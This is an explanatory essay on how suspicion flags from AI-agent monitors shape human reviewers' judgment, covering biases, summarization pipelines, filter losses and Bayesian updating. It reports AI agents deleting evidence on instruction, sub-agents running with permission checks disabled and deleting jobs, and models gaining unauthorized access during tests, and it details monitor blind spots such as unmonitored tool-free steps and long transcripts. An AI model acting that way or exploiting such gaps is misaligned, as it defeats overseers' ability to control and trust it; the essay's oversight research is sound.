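# How machine-generated suspicion flags shape the judgment of human overseers

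## What a suspicion flag is and what its reviewer must decide

A suspicion flag is a machine's signal that something deserves a closer look. It may be a label, a score or a place in a ranking. Banks use flags to pick out odd payments, and hospitals use them to mark spots on a scan. Companies that run AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision) now depend on them because agents produce far more activity than people can read. An automated system reads all of it, and a person sees only what the system passes on. Research can test whether that person can still judge a case independently after a machine has called it suspicious. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people treat machine advice, at first mostly in aviation.

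### The deleted log files

A coding agent repairing a failing program on a company's server might delete a directory of log files, the records that software keeps of its own activity. The company's monitoring system flags the deletion and sends it to a member of staff with the one-line summary "possible attempt to hide activity". That is one explanation, but at least four others would also account for the missing files.

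- The agent was hiding something it had done.
- The task told the agent to clean up when it finished, and the logs were part of the mess.
- The disk filled up, and that triggered an automatic purge of old files.
- The company was running a planned test and had arranged the deletion itself.
- The monitor misread the files, which were temporary copies and not logs at all.

Concealment is another possible explanation. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a simulated company whose chief executive orders AI agents to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence. Some agents obeyed, sometimes after reasoning openly about what the messages showed. Those agents were both hiding evidence and following an instruction, so the explanations can overlap.

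Evidence also supports the ordinary explanations. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) reports a forensic study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that acts on its owner's computer. A routine cleanup policy can delete the entries for old sessions. OpenClaw also writes its runtime logs to the system's temporary directory, where files are often created and deleted, so a reviewer can't be sure from a deleted file's name or location whether anyone meant to keep it.

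Security teams still have good reason to watch for deleted logs, since intruders often erase their traces. MITRE's *Behavioral Detection of Indicator Removal Across Platforms* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, recommends looking for deletions that follow suspicious processes or a jump in access rights within a set time window. The suspicion there rests on the sequence of events. A cruder rule fires on the deletion alone, and its wording can claim much more than the facts show. The software company Datadog sold monitoring with a rule titled *Evidence hidden by deleting system log file*. That title gives the analyst both an observation, that a file was deleted, and a theory about why, that someone was hiding evidence. Datadog retired the rule in June 2026 in favour of rules that combine several signals.

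### What reaches the reviewer

The monitor is the automated system that reads activity and issues flags, and the reviewer is the person who judges whether flagged activity is a real problem. A flag can be just a score, such as 0.87, but it often comes with a triage summary, a short machine-written account of what happened and why it may be risky. A very short summary, such as "Possible attempt to hide activity", gives almost nothing but the reason for concern. An all-clear is a machine's verdict that an item is harmless. Monitors seldom state it explicitly. For example, if none of an agent's four hundred other actions that day reached a reviewer, the monitor has implicitly cleared them.

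Some systems give reviewers much more information. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use software tools, specifies a packet for human reviewers containing the user's objective, the relevant policy, the disputed stretch of activity, the state of the system before and after, and then the labels that automated judges gave the case, with their confidence. One condition for calling in a person is that the evidence "supports more than one plausible behavioral interpretation", so people get many of the cases that have competing explanations. For the deleted logs, a packet like this would show which files were deleted and whether the user had asked for a cleanup, and could show how full the disk was.

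The reviewer has to work out what happened, then why, and then whether it is a real problem. Gruber and Hilgert see the central difficulty as distinguishing what the agent did from what the user "requested, knew, or intended", and they recommend that investigators record the actions before explaining them. A flag worded "Possible attempt to hide activity" encourages the reviewer to start with an explanation instead.

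The record is also hard to use. Rerunning the agent may not help, because identical inputs can produce different traces. Reading the whole record is slow. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Even with the full log, users often cannot tell why an agent chose a tool or dropped a constraint.

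Even people who read the record sometimes disagree about it. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, draws on 100 agent runs labelled by five human annotators, who were unanimous on 68. Because the annotators disagreed on the other 32, it would be hard to tell whether a reviewer had simply sided with the machine on one of those.

### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

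Psychologists have names for three things that might go wrong next. To see how they differ, suppose a full disk is the true explanation for the log files.

Anchoring occurs when a starting value or suggestion pulls a later judgment toward it more than its information justifies. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had subjects watch a wheel of fortune spin, say whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

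A wheel's result is unrelated to the United Nations, so that whole twenty-point gap is error. A monitor's score does reflect the activity and is a kind of evidence, so a careful reviewer should move some way towards it. How far depends on how often such flags turn out to be right, and only movement beyond that is bias.

Researchers often measure the movement as the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

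A reviewer who put the chance of concealment at 20%, saw a score of 80% and settled on 50% moved 30 of the 60 points toward the machine's score, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero would mean ignoring the machine, and a weight of one would mean adopting its number. The measure requires a first estimate, which a reviewer who sees the case and the flag together never forms.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside the image. The AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues read this as moderate anchoring, but they also note that giving half weight to independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, so the weight alone is weak evidence of bias. In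 about 7% of cases, an expert gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one from the AI, which is harder to explain away.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The report also notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for their decisions.

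The bias produces commission errors, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those on average, against 0.18 for students without an aid. It also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Over the whole session, the aided students still did better than the unaided group, with about 89% correct responses against 84%, so removing the aid would not have improved their overall performance.

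Skitka then asked why people follow a wrong instruction. In paper scenarios that set the computer's recommendation beside the gauge reading and stated how reliable each was, the overall preference for the computer disappeared. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had never looked at the gauges, rather than weighing and dismissing them. This does not quite fit the official wording about "discounting". Putting the disk record on the same screen as the flag should help reviewers who fail to look at the record, but it may not help those who look and discount it. Paper scenarios carry none of the workload of a real shift, so the question remains open.

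Confirmation bias is seeking or reading evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the experimental literature, stresses that it is usually unwitting and that it appears even when people have no stake in the answer. One route to it is simply having a single explanation in mind. Evidence helps to decide between a hypothesis H and its rivals only to the extent that the likelihood ratio

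p(evidence | H) / p(evidence | not H)

differs from 1. Evidence with a ratio far from 1 is diagnostic. Say the agent told nobody about the deletion. An agent with something to hide would keep quiet, but an automatic purge would not announce itself either, so the silence has a ratio close to 1 and should barely count. A reviewer who is thinking only of concealment sees that the silence fits and takes it as support. Nickerson cites evidence that people often do just this, asking how well an observation suits their own hypothesis and forgetting to ask how well it suits the others.

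The three biases are easiest to tell apart by what the reviewer does with the disk record, which shows a full disk and a purge at the minute of the deletion. An anchored reviewer understands the record but only lowers their estimate from 80% to 40%, when the record would justify 5%. A reviewer with automation bias never opens the record and files the case as concealment, which is a commission error. If the same agent had copied a password file an hour later without raising a flag, and the reviewer never looked there, that would be an omission error. A reviewer with confirmation bias opens the record and decides that the agent must have filled the disk on purpose to have an excuse.

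Real cases will mix these, and researchers do not strictly separate the labels. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, treat anchoring on machine advice as an aspect of automation bias.

### The verdict and the explanations behind it

A flag may affect a reviewer's judgment in two ways. It may move the verdict, so that more cases end as "real problem" than the evidence warrants. It may also cause hypothesis narrowing, which means that the reviewer considers fewer explanations, or looks in fewer places, than they would have without the flag. Either effect can occur without the other. A reviewer may think only of concealment, find nothing to support it and close the case. Another may consider all five explanations and still lean too far towards the one in the summary.

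*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) compares how people review AI-generated video advertisements with and without the findings of AI judges. Reviewers who could see the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same advertisements without the findings marked 26% on average. One of the two had also done the earlier round, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without them.

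The verdict moved a lot, but the study cannot show how much of the movement was error, because nobody independently established which of those scenes were faulty. The flags may have drawn attention to real defects that people miss unaided. As an explanation, each finding also named a kind of problem, such as garbled text or a wrong colour, and when reviewers accepted a finding, they kept the machine's kind 91% of the time. The software partly explains that figure, because it copies the machine's kind into the form unless the reviewer changes it. But a triage summary at the top of a ticket works in much the same way, since the words are already there and replacing them takes effort.

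Scoring only reviewers' verdicts will not reveal whether they have narrowed the range of explanations they consider. If the agent really was hiding something, a reviewer who weighed five explanations and a reviewer who thought of one will both write "real problem". Their scores can't distinguish them until a case comes along in which the summary names the wrong cause. Passi and Singh report a similar fault in an agent's own work. A laboratory had asked the agent to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies, but it used the speed of one fly instead. That speed happened to be close enough to the average to fall within tolerance, so anyone who checked only the output would have passed it.

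A reviewer can also reach the correct verdict through a wrong explanation, and the remedy then addresses the wrong problem. Suppose a manager told the agent to delete the logs to cover up a fraud. A reviewer who decides that the agent was concealing its own actions is right that the problem is real, but the company restricts the agent while the manager continues the fraud. If the monitor instead mistook temporary copies for logs, a reviewer who closes the case as a requested cleanup is right that no harm was done, but the monitor keeps making the same mistake. To detect narrowing, an experimenter has to record which explanations the reviewer considered and which records they opened.

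### Other people who judge machine suspicion

Few researchers have studied people who review flagged AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from occupations where people have had to judge machine output for longer. In the best-known disaster, from fraud investigation, Britain's Post Office trusted the shortfalls its Horizon accounting system reported and wrongly prosecuted more than 700 branch managers between 1999 and 2015, despite contradictory evidence and internal warnings about the software (TechTarget, *What is automation bias*). Judges see risk scores for defendants, police officers get computer matches for faces and fingerprints, and some child-protection offices score incoming reports about families. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen gave people a pretrial case file with and without a risk score, and another in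 which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) adds case studies from driver assistance, airliners and air defence.

Most of the evidence comes from these fields, partly because researchers there can check whether a flag was right. A biopsy can show whether the flagged spot was cancer, and a researcher can show the same images to dozens of doctors with and without the flag. Monitoring of agents is recent, and companies hold the records. Bengio and colleagues list limited access to real-world data among the obstacles to studying how AI systems affect the people who use them.

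Neither radiology nor criminal investigation fully matches the review of suspicion flags. A flag that reads "Possible attempt to hide activity" suggests an intention, so it is more like a tip-off in a criminal inquiry or a fraud alert than a mark on a mammogram, which only points to a place. But the reviewer's working conditions are closer to those of a radiologist in a screening programme than to those of a detective, because the reviewer and the radiologist both work through a long queue of mostly harmless cases with little time for each.

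## How flags and summaries are made, and what they leave out

Several programs process a case before it reaches a reviewer. One records the activity, another summarizes part of the record, and others label the result and determine whether a person should review it. Every step discards some information, and some steps add words that the reviewer will later read as a description of what happened.

In the earlier example of the deleted log files, suppose the coding agent worked for two hours and ran three hundred commands. Four entries in the raw log help explain why the files disappeared: the user's request to tidy up at the end, a warning that the disk was full, the command that deleted the directory, and a line in which the agent reasoned that nobody needed the old files. A person who read the whole log would find all four, but on most days nobody reads it.

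### What the monitor reads

A monitor can flag only the activity it reads, and companies don't run monitors on everything. Anthropic's April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes two monitors for the agents its own employees use. The first reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. For most employees, it covers all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. The second also reads the prompts, but only for a 25% sample of actions from those tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic. It also reads whatever the first monitor flags. Because agent transcripts usually contain many actions, even the 25% sample includes most of the prompts from the common tools.

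In the log-file case, the request to tidy up is in the user's prompt, and the first monitor would not see it unless the agent mentioned it. The agent's own explanation could also be missing. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic was by August leaving out every step in which an agent used no tools, on the theory that such a step cannot do harm. An agent might well explain itself in one of those steps.

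Monitors miss more in long records, even when they read them in full. Anthropic placed difficult test cases between two stretches of harmless text, each 200,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Detection fell from 87% to 32% for a monitor that reasons before it answers, and from 90% to 5% for one that does not. Anthropic considers this test less representative of real use because its live system checks each transcript at many points.

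Some activity is not monitored at all. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of a later company report, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor covered these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

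A flag can also be missing because of a software setting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting that, from May 2025 to April 2026, disabled both the filters on contractors' conversations and the logging of anything the filters would have caught. When Anthropic later ran another Claude model over the saved transcripts, the model marked 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. All but 62 came from red-teaming, meaning staged attacks that test the defences, and rud.is reports that Anthropic found no concerning misuse in the 62. The outcome seems to have been harmless, but for eleven months reviewers received no flags from this traffic because of the setting, not because the conversations were clean.

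### From log to summary

A program has to shorten the material a monitor reads so that people can review it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for a feature, launched in October 2024, that lets its Claude model operate a computer. The system is designed to find customers who misuse the model, rather than agents that misbehave on their own. Anthropic has since used the same technique in monitoring its internal agents.

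The team needed to detect misuse that ordinary classifiers handle badly. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click doesn't reveal which, so a classifier that scores one interaction at a time can miss the pattern. It also usually detects only the kinds of harm it was trained on.

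In the first step of hierarchical summarization, a language model summarizes each interaction separately in a few hundred tokens, though the original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary follows a fixed outline that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used.

A model then reads hundreds of these short summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a second summary of the overall pattern. This usage summary breaks the activity down by type, analyses the potential harms and cites representative interactions so a person can look them up. The model works from the short summaries, so it cannot recover anything they left out.

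The instructions also define tiers of harm, with examples of behaviour for each. The model assigns a tier to a single interaction or to a whole pattern of use, and Anthropic uses the tier to decide which cases a person reviews. The model also has instructions to flag overtly harmful activity even when the definitions do not cover it, which is how it picked up attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives.

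When the log files go through the same process, the model has to infer an intent because the outline has a place for one. Both "removed old logs after completing the repair" and "removed records of its own activity" fit the deletion. The summary could easily omit the disk warning, which is one line out of thousands. If the agent deleted files in another session too, the second summary may describe the two events as "a pattern of removing records". A reviewer who reads that phrase will see neither the disk warning nor the wording of the user's request unless the model cited the right interaction and the reviewer opens it.

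The label comes from a list the company wrote in advance. The list for Anthropic's internal monitors, which thezvi quotes, includes severe violations of the user's intent, deliberate sabotage, and attempts to make agents harder to observe. The deleted logs fit the last category best, which could be where the word "attempt" in the flag comes from. The list has no category for an event that is merely hard to explain. thezvi proposes adding one for anything where the monitor cannot determine what is going on and why. A flag in that category could reach the reviewer without an accusation.

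A threshold then turns the label or score into a yes or no. In April 2026, each of Anthropic's two monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read. Reviewers don't see cases just below the threshold, and cases just above it look the same in the queue as cases far above it unless the ticket also shows the score.

### How accurate the summaries are

To check their summaries, Sumers and colleagues had members of Anthropic's safeguards team compare summaries of single interactions, some from staged attacks and some from real use, with the original prompts and replies. The team rated accuracy (whether the summary contained anything invented) and completeness (whether it captured everything important) on a four-point scale. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm and 98% complete enough. These figures include summaries given the second-best grade, "Mostly",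 which allowed minor deficiencies.

These figures measure how well one text matches another. The check did not test whether people judge a case differently after reading the summary than after reading the log. A summary could pass on both counts and still change a reader's judgment. "The agent deleted the log directory and did not tell the user" may be true and mention the most important event, but it would still make many readers suspect concealment. The raters also had the original in front of them, whereas a working reviewer starts with the summary.

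Usage summaries are harder to check because they contain broader inferences, so Anthropic tested them during real reviews. Reviewers read the summary first and, if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, read the cited prompts and a random sample of prompts. Sumers and colleagues found the summaries "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". They then scored the harm labels against the reviewers' verdicts and revised the summarizer's instructions to improve the results.

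This is partly circular, because the verdicts used as the answer key came from people who had already read the machine's account. If the account swayed them, it caused some of the agreement that was then counted in the machine's favor. The cited prompts only partly solve the problem, since the model that wrote the account also chose them. The random sample is a better check, because it contains whatever the user happened to be doing. But reviewers looked at it only if the summary had already worried them, so a summary that left out a violation could have ended the review. Sumers and colleagues give no sign that this happened often, though their procedure would have had trouble detecting it.

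*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google, found many more errors. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarized investigators' notes from 50 closed security incidents, ten each of cloud intrusion, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Fifteen security analysts then read the files and compared the machine's summaries with those colleagues had written at the time, shown side by side in random order. In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 128 times. The machine's summary omitted important details in 73 comparisons (35%) and contained factual errors in 89 (42%).

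Investigators' notes are hard to summarize because people write down hypotheses as they work. A file can therefore contain outdated or contradictory statements, and the summarizer has to work out which ones still hold. An agent's log poses the same problem, since it contains early guesses about a broken program alongside what the agent later learned.

The gap between 42% and the 4% of summaries that failed Anthropic's accuracy check is smaller than it looks. Kramer and colleagues counted errors that came up when experts compared two versions, while Anthropic asked whether a summary was good enough for a decision about harm. The source material also differed, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is now several generations old, so current models probably make fewer mistakes. The finding about human correction may be more lasting. When analysts edited the machine's drafts, two other analysts preferred the edited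 version in 116 comparisons and the purely human one in only 17. Those editors had the incident file, but a triage summary usually reaches the reviewer uncorrected.

### Filters and the queue

Monitors flag far more than people can read, so companies filter the flags again. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in February 2026 a monitor checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of the company's employees. It produced about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and another tool summarized the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or roughly one transcript for every 500 flags. The number of full transcripts read had risen to about 50 a week by April and was the same in the August report.

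The February monitor caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks in three staged sets, but Anthropic had not measured how many real problems the filter behind it threw away. In April, Anthropic reported a small test in which staff planted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic. The filter, which removes 95% of the flags it receives from the second monitor, let four of them through. Five cases are too few to estimate the true rate well, because a filter that lost half of all real problems would still let through at least four of the five nearly 20% of the time. Anthropic also changes the filter regularly without measuring again. According to thezvi's account of the August results, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but on two of the tests it also lost most of the true ones.

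Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first stage of the filter flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on the routes to severe harm that most worry Anthropic. The company would have liked to see them, since the deletions clearly went against what the users wanted. A filter built this way is more likely to pass on cases that resemble what its designers consider dangerous. Reviewers who never see accidental deletions could come to expect intent behind every one.

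OpenAI's reviewers get a similar number of cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that the company had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or about 45 a week, set off moderate alerts, which went to its safety and security teams. None reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. Many of the alerts came from deliberate red-teaming, so "a planned test", one of the five explanations for the missing log files, must often be the right one at OpenAI. OpenAI also says that the monitor caught every interaction that employees had reported separately, but this is a fairly easy standard to meet because employees report only what they notice.

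Anthropic has also searched old records on a much larger scale. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed some transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

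People could not have done this by hand. The median analyst in the comparison by Kramer and colleagues spent three minutes and 23 seconds on each incident, and at that speed 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 260 working years. A search for network addresses cleared the other 472 million, but it could not detect misconduct that needed no internet connection. Even a model that reads the whole transcript can still miss misconduct, because the reasoning of the system it monitors can sway it.

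Anthropic found that its human reviewers, who are the last to check a flag, had wrongly dismissed some flags on faulty training environments as false alarms. In other cases, software acts before a person does. After the July incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier that looks for a model trying to break out of its test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so the record that person reviews stops at the flag. If a classifier like this had stopped the coding agent at its deletion command, the reviewer could not have found out whether the agent would have gone on to tell the user about the cleanup or to delete the backups.

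## How far a flag should move a careful reviewer

A flag is evidence, so a careful reviewer should become more suspicious after seeing one. How much more suspicious depends on how rare real problems are, how often the monitor flags them, and how often it flags harmless activity.

### One million sessions

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

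odds after the flag = odds before the flag × p(flag | real problem) / p(flag | harmless)

The fraction on the right is the flag's likelihood ratio.

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions, and 100 of them contain a real problem. A monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That gives 90 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so the flag's positive predictive value, the share of flagged sessions that contain a real problem, is about 8%.

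Working in odds gives the same answer. Before the flag, the odds that the session is harmful are 1 to 9,999. The flag's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.001, or 900, which raises the odds to about 1 to 11. Even after this 900-fold increase, the reviewer should think the session is probably harmless.

Many people would guess a much higher figure because they ignore the base rate, the share of all sessions that are bad. If they hear that a monitor catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand, a flag sounds close to proof.

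Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a similar case for software that detects break-ins. A small computer installation might log 1,000,000 audit records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false-alarm rate, catching just 70% of intrusions would lower the share of real alarms only to 58%. False alarms affect this share far more than missed intrusions do because almost all the records are harmless. Likewise, in the million sessions, catching all 100 bad ones would raise the monitor's positive predictive value from 8% to 9%, while making a tenth as many false flags would raise it to 47%.

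The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which companies don't know. With 10 bad sessions in a million, fewer than 1% of the same monitor's flags would be right. With 1,000, 47% would be. The invented monitor also flags unusually few sessions. Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic they read, before any filtering. If the invented monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, its positive predictive value would drop below 1%.

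These figures apply to a reviewer who knows only that the monitor raised a flag, and further evidence should change them. Suppose the reviewer of the deleted log files finds, in a part of the record that the monitor never read, that the agent also deleted the backups. If that is ten times as likely in a bad session as in a harmless one, the odds of a real problem rise from 1:11 to about 10:11, and the reviewer should now put the chance of one at about 47%.

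### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose the reviewer finds no such thing. They open the log, see the command that deleted the directory, and think it looks bad. They judge a line like that ten times as likely in a bad session as in a good one, multiply the odds by ten, and again arrive at 47%.

This time the answer is wrong, because that line is the reason the monitor raised the flag. The correct ratio has to take the flag into account:

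p(evidence | real problem, flag) / p(evidence | harmless, flag)

If the monitor flags sessions because they contain this kind of command, the harmless sessions it flags contain one too. The ratio is then close to 1, and the reviewer should stay at 8%. By multiplying again, the reviewer has in effect assumed that the monitor raises only a tenth as many false flags as it really does.

Reading the line is still worthwhile because the reviewer may find new evidence, such as a sign that the files were temporary copies or a timestamp that the monitor ignored. Finding the line where the triage summary said it would be does not count as new evidence.

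Economists call this error correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already reflects the key test results, and counts them again. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, use a coefficient, λ, for the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When the person and the AI are equally well informed, the best weight on each one's evidence is 1/(1 + λ). This falls from full weight when there is no overlap to half when the overlap is complete, so that shared evidence counts only once. People who ignore the overlap give full weight to both. Amin and colleagues prove that such people can make worse decisions with an informative AI signal than with none, and the danger is greatest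 when the AI is weak and mostly repeats what they know.

Radiologists seem to count evidence twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 of them read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. In the model that best fits their answers, they treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, but a correct update would have lowered them. The patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did improve their performance. For a reviewer of agents, the closest equivalent to that history would be a user's request that the monitor had not read.

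The same radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. In the best-fitting model, they put a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on their own, when a correct update would give each a weight of 1. Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a language model's help. The workers gave the AI's answers about a quarter of the weight they deserved, though the data rule out that they completely neglected the overlap.

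Double counting exaggerates the effect of a flag and underweighting reduces it, so a reviewer could make both errors and end up near the right number. Kong and colleagues show that some distrust can protect people who ignore the overlap between their evidence and the AI's. The online workers shared little evidence with the AI (λ was about 0.07 for one model and 0.13 for the other). A reviewer who reads the log lines that triggered the flag shares far more, so double counting can exaggerate the flag's effect much more.

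### Where to draw the line

The reviewer also has to turn a belief into a verdict. Signal detection theory separates two influences on that verdict, sensitivity and the decision criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer can tell real problems from harmless cases. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average real problem and the average harmless case on the reviewer's scale of suspicion. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. With a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion, a reviewer catches 69% of real problems and mistakes 31% of harmless cases for problems. The decision criterion, written β, is how strong the evidence must be before the reviewer calls a case a real problem. It is a likelihood ratio, so a β of 20 means the evidence must be at least 20 times as likely under a real problem as under a harmless explanation.

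Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best criterion. In terms of costs, it is

β = (1 − base rate) / base rate × (cost of a false accusation / cost of a miss)

where each cost is the extra loss compared with the right verdict. If both errors cost the same, the best criterion for a random session among the million is 9,999. A flag divides this by its likelihood ratio of 900, which leaves about 11. An all-clear raises it about tenfold, to roughly 100,000. These adjustments depend only on the monitor's accuracy, and a skilled reviewer should make the same ones as a novice, whatever the two errors cost. The formula assumes that the reviewer's own evidence is independent of the monitor's, so the log line that triggered the flag can't also help to reach the threshold of 11.

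The relative harm of the two possible errors can change a reviewer's verdict without changing their belief about the session. If missing a real problem is 100 times as bad as making a false accusation, the criterion for a flagged session falls to 0.11. The reviewer should then escalate unless their own evidence favours a harmless explanation by more than nine to one, so they would escalate many sessions that they rightly believed were harmless. A high escalation rate is therefore poor evidence of anchoring, and experimenters looking for anchoring should ask reviewers for a probability as well as a verdict.

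In laboratory tasks, people usually shift their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students sort rectangles by length into intact and defective factory items, advised by a red or green light. When the students could barely tell the items apart and the light was accurate, the ideal gap between their cutoffs under red and green lights was 3.9 standard deviations, but the actual gap averaged 2.0. When the students were accurate and the light was poor, the ideal and average actual gaps were both 0.7.

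People give useless warnings too much weight. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer found that students kept responding to a warning light throughout the experiment, even in conditions where it had no connection with what they were trying to detect. Meyer and Kuchar conclude from several such studies that people rely too much on worthless aids and too little on good ones. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found the same pattern in a belief-updating experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.

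If this carries over to reviewers, they might react too little to a flag with a likelihood ratio of 900 and too much to a familiar log line that adds almost no evidence. But the laboratory tasks were much easier to learn from. Douer and Meyer's students found out after every trial whether they had been right, and 40% of their items were defective. Reviewers of agents seldom get such feedback, and most of their cases are harmless.

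### Alarms and silence

This section has so far treated the monitor's accuracy as fixed, but its designers choose the threshold at which it raises a flag. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed cockpits, power stations and automated factories in which a person checks an alarm's output. They treated the alarm and the person as two imperfect detectors with partly overlapping information. Designers usually choose the threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best results from the alarm and the person together, because those results also depend on the person's workload and way of monitoring.

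In the example of the million sessions, suppose the company lowers its monitor's threshold. The monitor now catches more of the bad sessions, 99 out of 100, but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which brings the total to about 10,100 flags. If reviewers have time to check 1,000 of these, chosen at random, they will see about 10 of the bad sessions, compared with about 83 at the old threshold.

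People also respond to a monitor when it raises no flag. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well). In the original example, fully compliant reviewers would treat every flag as a real problem and be wrong on 92% of them. Fully reliant reviewers would skip every unflagged session. Only about 1 in 100,000 of those sessions is bad, but the reviewers would still miss 10 of the company's 100 real problems.

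How readily reviewers should act on a flag (compliance) depends on how often flags are right, and how much they should trust the absence of one (reliance) depends on how often unflagged cases are fine. But *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) reports that false alarms affected both how people responded to alerts and how much they relaxed when there were none. Reviewers who have dismissed hundreds of false flags may therefore also trust the absence of a flag less, even though unflagged cases are as likely to be fine as before.

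### The movement left over

With the justified update as a standard, anchoring can have a working definition. It is the movement towards the flag that remains after subtracting what the flag's information justifies. In terms of odds, subtracting becomes dividing:

excess movement = (odds with the flag / odds without it) / the flag's likelihood ratio, given what the reviewer already knows

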